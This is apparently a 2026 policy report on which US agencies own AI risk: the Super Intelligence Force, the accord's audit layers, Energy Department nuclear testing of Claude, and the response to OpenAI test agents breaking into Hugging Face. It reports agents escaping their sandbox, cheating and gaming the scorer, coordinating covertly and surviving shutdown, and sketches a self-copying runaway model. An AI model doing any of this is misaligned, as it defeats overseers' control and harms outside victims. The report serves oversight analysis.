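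|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Carrying out the White House Accord, with the National Cyber Director |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor, vice chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson, vice chair | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |

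Michael, who will design the incident reporting system, also argued with Anthropic over its Defense Department contract. Anthropic is still in court with his department and may hesitate to send him a frank account of its worst failures.

Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the other members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. Rice tried to settle the dispute over the armed Predator in 2001, when she was national security adviser.

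None of the four leaders comes from Commerce or Homeland Security. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, published the day after the announcement, Geller (2026) noted that CISA was missing even though the group was to work with critical infrastructure, CISA's main area of work outside the government. The infrastructure committee is instead chaired by Kupor, who runs the federal personnel agency and used to be a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. CISA may still contribute at a lower level, since Homeland Security is one of the departments the group is supposed to coordinate with.

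At the first meeting, the members also agreed to commission the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel drawn mostly from outside government, to study AI risk. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton said Sacks would lead a risk study, apparently this one. The Department of Labor will handle workforce and economic effects.

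The list is broader than Executive Order 14409, which covered only cyber capabilities. Model control is close to loss of control, the danger that agencies were least likely to take responsibility for. But a study only brings that danger to someone's attention. An agency that took responsibility for it would need to monitor developers while they train and test their models.

### The Justice Department's task force

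Clayton told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department later set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force for this purpose. It created the task force in a memorandum of October 13, two days before the Force adopted its charter, and announced it on November 5. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) names the task force's leaders as Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche.

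The new task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends which cases to prioritize, and writes guidance for prosecutors. It is also the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on it, according to National Law Review.

The task force can ask prosecutors to contact it before they open an investigation involving AI and again before they file charges. This is meant to keep offices from disrupting each other's cases. If prosecutors in California and the National Security Division were both pursuing thieves who copied a developer's weights, for example, one office might arrest a minor suspect just as the other was about to identify the government behind the theft. According to National Law Review, the process doesn't appear to require separate approval, but it will probably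 slow investigations. It would also let a company's lawyers make their case to the task force as well as to the local prosecutor.

The memorandum concerns misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other illegal conduct. The task force also takes over the work of the group the department set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, some of which require developers to report incidents.

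### The White House Accord

The companies' side of the arrangement is based on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document that Trump and six executives signed on September 29. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI, so the government's two voluntary arrangements cover different sets of companies.

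The signatories committed to four layers of control.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and sees that the company acts on them.

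The accord covers training as well as release, unlike the government's 30 days of access under Executive Order 14409. On paper, it therefore applies to the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* also quotes him saying the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Infosecurity Magazine reports that the document says Congress or regulators might one day turn its measures into binding rules. Until then, a company that ignored it would probably face only embarrassment and the president's anger. The FTC might be an exception, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers and has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. If a developer told its customers that an outside auditor had checked its models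 when no one had, Ferguson might have a case.

Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead the working group on carrying out the accord, but people chosen by the companies do most of the monitoring. The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and the accord sets no common method for testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. If an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring would miss an agent leaving its test environment, the auditor reports this to the developer's board.

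Clayton has cited the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for overseeing AI. The law requires companies listed on the stock exchange to hire auditors, but that did not stop Enron, an energy company, from hiding its debts before it collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting and other services than for the audit. Congress then created a board that writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The SEC oversees that board, so Clayton knows from experience how much oversight it takes to make an audit trustworthy to investors. Under the accord, companies also hire their own auditors, but no law requires them to and no similar board oversees the auditors.

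On December 3, officials met the six companies and set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists from a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

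Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems right, because anyone will now be able to ask OpenAI on January 1 who its auditor is. But the order of the dates is odd, since an auditor hired in December may arrive a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against. The January deadline also falls 12 days before the Force's term ends, which leaves little time to respond to a company that misses it.

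### Whether the Force can own the risk

The administration's best evidence for the Force is how quickly it has acted. CISA's reporting rule for cyberattacks will have taken almost five years. Clayton's group demanded reports on AI within about a week of its creation, and within two months it had agreed dates with most of the leading American developers. The Force also has several cabinet secretaries as members, whereas an official at CAISSI with an alarming test result might need weeks to reach one.

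In an interview that MeriTalk summarized, Kupor argued, like Clayton, that existing liability laws cover AI developers. But he also promised that the government would verify developers' safety claims, adding, "We're not just going to sit around and wait." These positions are hard to reconcile, because verifying a claim about an unreleased model requires someone to examine the model, and the developer can still refuse.

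They also argue that caution has dangers. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", because China or another adversary might gain capabilities that the United States couldn't answer. This argument is strong for cyberattacks, since the country with the best models can find and patch its own flaws first. It is much weaker for loss of control, because the leading laboratory is the one training the models most likely to cause trouble. Whether to slow developers down is also a separate question from who in the government should be responsible for them. The United States put one agency in charge of its whole hydrogen bomb program while still racing the Soviet Union to build the weapons.

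Democrats in Congress have criticized the Force. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, Hindustan Times reports, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity.

The critics are mostly right on the six elements. The Force's mandate is to coordinate and to study, and neither Trump's post nor the reported charter makes it responsible for preventing any particular danger. Its legal authority belongs to its members. They still have more authority than Sacks had, since Ferguson's commission can order developers to answer questions and Hegseth's department can cancel their contracts, but each may use a power only for the purpose Congress gave it. The Force depends on companies' willingness to report information. Its leaders know law, finance and the technology business, while most of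 the government's experts on testing models work at CAISSI and the NSA. The Force has no known budget of its own.

Whether Clayton is answerable is harder to judge. Committees of Congress can call him to testify, whereas the White House refused to let Ridge testify. But the committees that know Clayton best oversee intelligence and do much of their work in private, and he could reasonably reply that developers' safety practices were never his department's job. After February, the Force may not have a chair for them to call.

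A temporary body can still lead to a permanent one. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security about 13 months after Ridge started at the White House, partly because his difficulties had become obvious. Clayton's report could recommend something similar for AI. According to Yeni Safak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, the group's assignment includes considering what Congress might do, although its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

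## The Energy Department's national laboratories as a home for AI security

If Clayton's report recommends a permanent agency for AI, Congress could build it around the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, where some scientists already spend their careers on classified weapons work. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put a mandatory testing program for advanced AI in the department.

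### Who runs the laboratories

The government owns the laboratories, but contractors run all except one. A subsidiary of Honeywell manages Sandia, for example, while the University of California, Texas A&M and the nonprofit Battelle jointly manage Los Alamos. The department sets each laboratory's work, grades the contractor every year and can replace it. Because the contractor employs the scientists, it can pay them more than the civil service would, which would help it compete for AI experts.

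The weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992, and since then the laboratories' scientists have assessed the warheads using old test data, experiments on parts and computer simulations. This work requires security clearances and some of the world's fastest computers, on networks that can handle classified data.

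The NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said the agency had been the leading customer for such computers for 30 years, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. But companies now invest far more in AI than the government does, and Williams admitted that it "can no longer set the pace". His agency had just authorized its first cloud system for secret and restricted data, which it set up with Amazon.

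The NNSA also guards plutonium and enriched uranium, and has removed such material from dozens of countries. Its laboratories have a less reassuring record of protecting files. In the 1990s a Los Alamos scientist copied nuclear weapons codes onto portable tapes, and investigators never found several of them. Congress created the NNSA in 1999 partly because of that case. A model's weights are also files, so storing them in a weapons laboratory would not guarantee their safety.

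### Testing Claude on nuclear questions

In April 2024 the NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could not do this alone, because its staff could check an answer against published physics but not against the secret facts that determine whether a design works. A retired weapons scientist would know those facts but could not legally share them with the company. Even by confirming that an answer was correct, the government might reveal restricted data.

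The public knows little about what the tests found. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the work was so sensitive.

The two sides then built a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows.

1. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to find out what they would reveal.
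2. The agency used the results to write a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. The company generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the cycle.

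The artificial prompts helped both sides because Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not disclose its secrets. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

Anthropic published the results in August 2025. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. If there were exactly 300 prompts, the classifier missed about 11 of roughly 220 harmful ones.

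Eighty harmless conversations is a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100 would still have about a 45 percent chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, harmful conversations are extremely rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of them, but at a 1 percent error rate it would also flag some 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of its alarms would be false.

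The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of its traffic. During a crisis in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which reviews flagged conversations together, labeled those conversations harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The company hasn't published a detection rate or a false alarm rate for real conversations.

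Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, dismissed Anthropic's promise as security theater. She argued that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a model can't repeat a secret missing from its training data, but it might collect scattered public facts or correct a user's mistakes, and only someone who knows the secrets can tell whether the result is dangerous. The NNSA knows them, but it hasn't released findings that would let outsiders decide between her view and Anthropic's.

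The partnership was also fragile. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, the department began reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of Claude. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an agency statement that leaves open whether the nuclear tests would continue. A court soon blocked the order, but the Pentagon's contract dispute had already put an unrelated safety program at risk.

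### The Genesis Mission

Most of the department's newer AI work is about using the technology. On November 24, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, which created the Genesis Mission and put the Energy Department in charge of it. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). Its purpose is to build a shared AI platform across the laboratories and double the productivity of American research within ten years.

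The department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, on December 18, according to Power Magazine's *DOE’s ‘Genesis Mission’ Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity*. In March 2026 it offered $293 million for projects on 26 scientific and technical problems. By October it had chosen 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) shows that the largest awards announced in October, $159 million for 12 projects, also went to scientific research.

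FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission and companies another $2.5 billion, as computing, access to models and similar help. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, which is still nearly 47 times CAISSI's budget.

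Little of this involves checking frontier models for danger. In April 2026 Livermore and the department's cybersecurity office opened the Mjölnir testbed, where power companies and their suppliers can upload an AI model and see how well it withstands attack. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* explains that users can compare models before connecting one to the grid. This helps utilities choose a product, which is different from examining a developer's new model before release. The department doesn't appear to have announced any such examination in 2026, although its laboratories may have taken part in classified tests through the interagency taskforce that Commerce's center chairs.

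### What Energy could offer

The case for the Energy Department is strongest for risks that involve weapons secrets. No other civilian department has designed a nuclear bomb, and its laboratories also have expertise in biology. The department helped start the Human Genome Project in the 1980s, and several of its laboratories work on detecting pathogens. One department could therefore test a model for both nuclear and biological risks, which Executive Order 14409 does not assign to anyone.

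The classified computers might also help with loss of control. A laboratory could run an agent on machines with no internet connection and watch what it tried to do. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face from such machines. But developers would have to move their most valuable files into a government building, and they train and test models every day. The arrangement would therefore suit an occasional important test better than routine work.

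The Energy Department is also harder to abolish than a White House task force, because Congress created it by law in 1977 and funds it every year. The directors of its weapons laboratories report each year on whether the warheads are safe and reliable. By law, the energy and defense secretaries may add comments but must send the reports to the president unchanged, so they can't suppress bad news. Congress could use the same rule to protect AI testers from White House pressure.

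### Promoter, customer and judge

The most obvious objection is that the department is supposed to promote AI. Making it responsible for AI safety while it runs the Genesis Mission would recreate the conflict that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. Supporters can answer that the NNSA has its own administrator and could do the testing while other offices promote AI. That would help, but both would still report to the same secretary. Williams described his job within the Genesis Mission as running "the dark side of that", so the two roles are not fully separate now.

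The laboratories also depend on the companies they would judge. Claude was available across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Researchers at Oak Ridge got early access to Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer code. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, one of them says it cut work that could take months or years to something like days. A laboratory that had called a Google model unsafe might wonder whether Google would give it early access to the next one. Anthropic cited the nuclear classifier when it announced its own Genesis partnership, so the safety work had become part of its case for a wider relationship.

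Companies have promised Genesis support worth more than five times what the Senate draft would provide. Testers need to know the technology well, and using a model is a good way to learn about it. But Congress could pay for the testing separately and forbid the testers' laboratory from accepting free computing or model access from those companies.

A third difficulty is that weapons scientists know more about bombs than about the behavior of AI agents. The laboratories are learning, and in October 2026 the department released technical guidance for researchers that covers AI safety and the monitoring of agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). The weapons laboratories also have decades of practice at judging weapons they can't fully test. That experience only partly applies to AI, because some models, unlike warheads, act differently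 when scientists are watching. To work on loss of control, Energy would have to hire much the same people as CAISSI, although it could probably pay them better.

Developers might prefer to deal with Commerce. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the administration to put Commerce's AI specialists at the center of any cyber testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). Companies often like the agency that asks least of them, so this request doesn't prove that Commerce would do the job better. But their preference matters while testing is voluntary, because a company can refuse to work with a tester it dislikes.

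The Energy Department regulates some private companies. It sets efficiency standards for refrigerators, and American firms need its permission to share certain nuclear technology abroad. Neither power lets it inspect a chatbot or delay a chatbot's release. The Commerce Department's testers also lack the authority to do either, so the lack of authority is more a reason to change the law than to choose another department.

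Secrecy is harder to fix. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* accepts that some secrecy is reasonable for knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities, and nuclear results need at least as much protection. But an agency used to classifying things may also classify findings that contain no weapons secrets, such as how often an agent ignores its instructions. The classifier project shows that the NNSA can share what it knows in a form useful to people without clearances when it chooses to. An agency publicly responsible for AI risk would have to do this routinely, even when the results embarrassed a partner.

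### Testing for someone else

The laboratories often work for other agencies. In 2007 the Idaho National Laboratory ran an experiment for the Department of Homeland Security in which engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it harmful commands from a computer. The test showed that hackers could physically destroy equipment on the power grid, but neither the laboratory nor the department could order power companies to fix the weakness.

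AI testing for Commerce would work in a similar way. If a laboratory found that a new model could help build a weapon, it would report this to CAISI and have no further role. If the Energy Department were responsible for the risk, the secretary would have to decide whether the developer could release the model and then defend that decision to Congress.

The department is well placed for the first role but poorly equipped for the second. It has deep expertise on weapons and a large budget, though Congress and the White House intend most of its AI money for research. Developers share information about frontier models with it voluntarily, and The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* describes the agreements with five leading developers as belonging to the Commerce Department. Since Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum, no public order has required the Energy Department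 to test commercial models. It also has no general power over the companies that build them. The energy secretary answers to Congress for the warheads and the laboratories, but could truthfully deny responsibility for a dangerous chatbot.

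## Who responded when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

The FBI heard about the July 2026 break-in because Hugging Face, the victim, noticed an attack and reported it to law enforcement. Nobody yet knew that OpenAI's agents had done it, so OpenAI, which could switch off the model, did not know it had anything to report.

### From May to July, date by date

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in closed environments with some safeguards turned off to see their full abilities. Many looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents shared an unauthorized message board between July 7 and 13, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test, and then spent days trying to trick the program that scored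 them.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* is the source for the fact that Hugging Face reported to law enforcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or heard | US agency on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of it | None |
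| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop | None |
| July 5–6 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and rebuilt it | OpenAI's incident responders, then JFrog, which makes the server's software | None |
| July 8–13 | Agents got back onto the internet and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account | None |
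| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent | The public and law enforcement | FBI |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face | No other agency |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its role | The public | No other agency |

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after the FBI had been told. OpenAI's account of its response mentions outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the affected companies, but no government agency. OpenAI may have contacted an agency without saying so, but no general federal law required it to contact one.

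OpenAI discovered its own role in the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating a separate alarm, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them because of the attack. The programmer Simon Willison called this his favorite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

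OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Staff came closest on July 5, when they opened a security incident and took the server offline. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. An outside agency that relied on those leaders for information would have known no more than they did.

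### An Australian health portal and American government sites

Hugging Face learned quickly who had attacked it, but the Australian government waited longer for news of a breach. In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The access was discovered in August, and the government was notified on September 10, at least ten weeks after the access and ten days after the discovery. Parliament took up the case at a hearing in October. American law has no general rule requiring a developer to warn a foreign government in such a case.

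Delays of this length are common. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, counted 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median company disclosed the incident 70 days after it began, and only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. OpenAI was faster, making its announcement ten days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. The count covers only incidents that became public, so it can't show how many companies never disclosed theirs.

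OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported in September. Federal civilian agencies must notify CISA of security incidents involving their systems, according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*. But an agency can report only what it notices, and it may not count an unsuccessful probe as an incident. OpenAI has the logs that would show which sites its agents tried, but it has no general duty to send them to CISA.

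### Inquiries after the fact

On July 31, within ten days of OpenAI's announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. They were concerned that the models had escaped and that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop the attack while it was happening. As the minority party, they could not issue a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September.

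On September 30 a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted it. The commission could establish whether a company misled its customers about safety, but it is less suited to finding out why an agent ignored its instructions.

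Private researchers carried out the most detailed outside investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, describe working at OpenAI for a total of six days. They said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period leaves out the warnings in May, June and early July, which matter most for judging whether OpenAI should have acted sooner.

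METR has since called for investigations closer to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which decides for itself what to examine after an airliner crash and can subpoena the airline's records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes two stages. Investigators would first establish the facts, including whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause, such as particular training runs that had rewarded the behavior, and test whether the developer's fix addressed it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body, might have adapted to this work, but Homeland Security dismissed its members in 2025.

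### Which plan applied

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a section on responding to AI incidents, but it mainly called for updates to guidance. NIST was to work with industry to add AI to response teams' standards and practices. CISA was to change its response playbooks so that federal security chiefs would consult their agencies' AI officers. The plan did not name anyone to take charge in an emergency.

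NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and then published a road map for responding to AI incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency may split its main response guide in two, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST warned that response procedures written for ordinary software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. The October practices on runaway agents were the first product aimed at events like the July break-in.

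The government's cyber plan fitted the attack on Hugging Face fairly well. Under PPD-41, the FBI would look for the attacker and CISA would help the victim. But the plan provides little help before a victim reports an attack. In its draft update, CISA (2024) describes a detection phase in which officials confirm a reported incident and judge whether it is significant. In May and June, officials had no report to confirm. Even in July, the known damage probably fell short of a "significant" incident. CISA also acknowledges in the draft that national preparedness needs further planning for more specific issues.

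Disaster plans assign agencies to lead on needs such as transport, firefighting and medical care. They would help if a runaway model caused a blackout, because people would need generators and shelter whatever the cause. But none assigns an agency to find the model and stop it.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when no hacking is involved. Suppose an agent that a bank has properly connected to its payment system starts sending thousands of payments nobody asked for. The Treasury would worry about the bank, the FBI would look for fraud and the bank's regulator would want the agent disconnected. The developer might be the only one who knew whether the same agent was about to do the same thing at 40 other banks, and no federal agency has the job of asking the developer. The White House could pick a lead agency when it happened, as it did in the 2021 fuel shortage, when it put the Energy Department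 in charge. That worked because the department already knew the fuel industry.

### Exercises and proposals

CISA ran the first federal tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours talking through an attack on an AI system. A second exercise that September set a similar problem in the financial sector. CISA used the results in a guide, published in January 2025, on what companies can voluntarily share with it. Both exercises mainly treated AI as something that attackers might target or exploit, so they were poor practice for responding to an agent that attacks without instructions.

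In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published an exercise in which players acted as the president's senior security advisers. They faced deadly cyberattacks and had to work out whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system acting alone was responsible. Their preferred response depended heavily on the answer, so RAND stressed the need to identify the source quickly. When Hugging Face disclosed a break-in in July 2026, nobody identified the source for at least four days, even though the company responsible was friendly and had the evidence on its own servers.

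RAND also studied three extreme ways of stopping an AI that had already spread around the world: a high-altitude nuclear explosion to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and another AI built to hunt the first. It found none of them dependable. In December, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) urged the task force to prepare for other safeguards to fail.

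Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the Commerce Department's testing center until 2026, thinks shutting down a runaway AI is harder than it sounds. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that the July break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. Those differences are very large, and one can doubt the comparison but still accept his narrower point about shutdown. Christiano also sits on the OpenAI Foundation board's safety and security committee, so he shares responsibility for overseeing the company he describes.

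### A runaway model's first 72 hours

Suppose a developer discovers at 6 p.m. on a Friday that its newest model is running without permission on rented servers at four cloud companies, three American and one European. The model has copied itself and is using other customers' accounts.

On Friday night the developer has to decide whom to call. The October practices advise it to warn everyone whose systems the model entered, including those that were not its final target, according to National Law Review. Telling CAISSI and the NSA is voluntary. The FBI and CISA take calls at night, but a center as small as CAISSI may not. No general federal deadline applies. Once CISA's reporting rule for infrastructure companies takes effect, the companies it covers will have 72 hours to report, so one that took the full time would report on Monday evening, when this scenario ends.

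The cloud companies can act first, because their contracts usually let them suspend an account used for an attack. They may hesitate if the account belongs to a hospital that needs its servers. The FBI could then ask a judge for a warrant. In 2021 a court let the FBI delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners first. An American warrant would not bind a purely European cloud company, so the FBI would need help from European police.

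Speed and coordination matter because surviving copies can multiply. Suppose there are 100 copies, every survivor starts five more each day, and the copies stay evenly spread across the four companies. If the three American companies find all of their copies each day but the European one does nothing, there are about 340 copies after three days. If all four find 90 percent of their copies each day, there are about 22. These growth rates are invented and may be far too high, since a frontier model needs expensive chips that are hard to use unnoticed. But the example shows why copies can keep multiplying if one company doesn't cooperate, even when the other three find all of theirs.

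By Saturday officials would probably be discussing an emergency declaration. Several are available.

| Declaration | Who makes it | What it adds | Why it may not stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant cyber incident under the Homeland Security Act | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the National Cyber Director | CISA's coordination and a response fund | Gives no power to shut down a private server |
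| Emergency under the Stafford Act, the main disaster law | The president | Federal aid to states | Pays for help with the damage |
| National emergency with economic powers | The president | Control over dealings with foreigners | Needs a threat from abroad |
| Wartime powers in the Communications Act | The president | Power to close wire communication facilities | Needs a war or threat of war, and may not cover cloud servers |

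PolicyRisk describes the first of these as combining the power to escalate with reporting and information sharing. It would be the natural choice for this scenario, and would mainly provide money and people to help the victims. A president could also try to stretch the Defense Production Act to cover the scenario, but lawyers would have to work out the legal argument over the weekend. No agency has a clear general power to order a developer and several cloud companies to shut down a model.

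Officials would also need information. If they suspect a crime, they can get it within hours through grand jury subpoenas and search warrants. The Commerce Department's surveys and the Federal Trade Commission's orders normally give recipients weeks to respond. Only the developer can explain how the model behaves when someone tries to stop it, so everyone would depend on being able to reach its engineers.

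Nobody is specifically responsible for telling other countries about these break-ins. The FBI could use a 24-hour international network of police contacts for computer crime, which includes most American allies but not China. CISA could call foreign cyber agencies, and the State Department could call embassies. A foreign government might hear from all three, or from none if each assumed another had called.

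Seventy-two hours may also be too short. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. On July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on July 29 it found another version still running. It missed that version even though the copies were on its own systems, its own staff were looking for them, and nobody could refuse the shutdown.

### Whether existing law is enough

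Some officials and lawyers think the government needs no new emergency powers. Clayton argues that current liability laws cover AI harms, and at its first meeting the Super Intelligence Force planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, according to NDTV. The July case supports this view. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack with ordinary defensive work, and the FBI can trace stolen credentials without a special AI law. OpenAI concludes in its own report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and recommends familiar measures such as limiting access and separating systems.

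New powers could also do harm. A president who could switch off any model at any cloud company might use that power in a political dispute. The conflict with Anthropic over the company's Defense Department contract makes that worry understandable.

The argument is convincing as long as everyone thinks a person is behind the attack. Federal hacking law mostly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If he is right, the FBI may have had a stronger basis for demanding evidence before OpenAI came forward than afterward. Victims could still sue for negligence, and a judge might still approve a warrant while the facts were unclear. But police can use their powers on the developer only once they suspect a crime, and OpenAI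 had its best chances to prevent this one while the agents were still inside its own network.

### Emil Michael's notification protocol

In October, the Force gave Michael the job of closing that gap. The White House wants "early warnings and systemized notifications" from laboratories about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". As of November 30, companies still decided for themselves what to report and when. If the Force ends on schedule in February, the protocol will need a permanent office to receive the reports.

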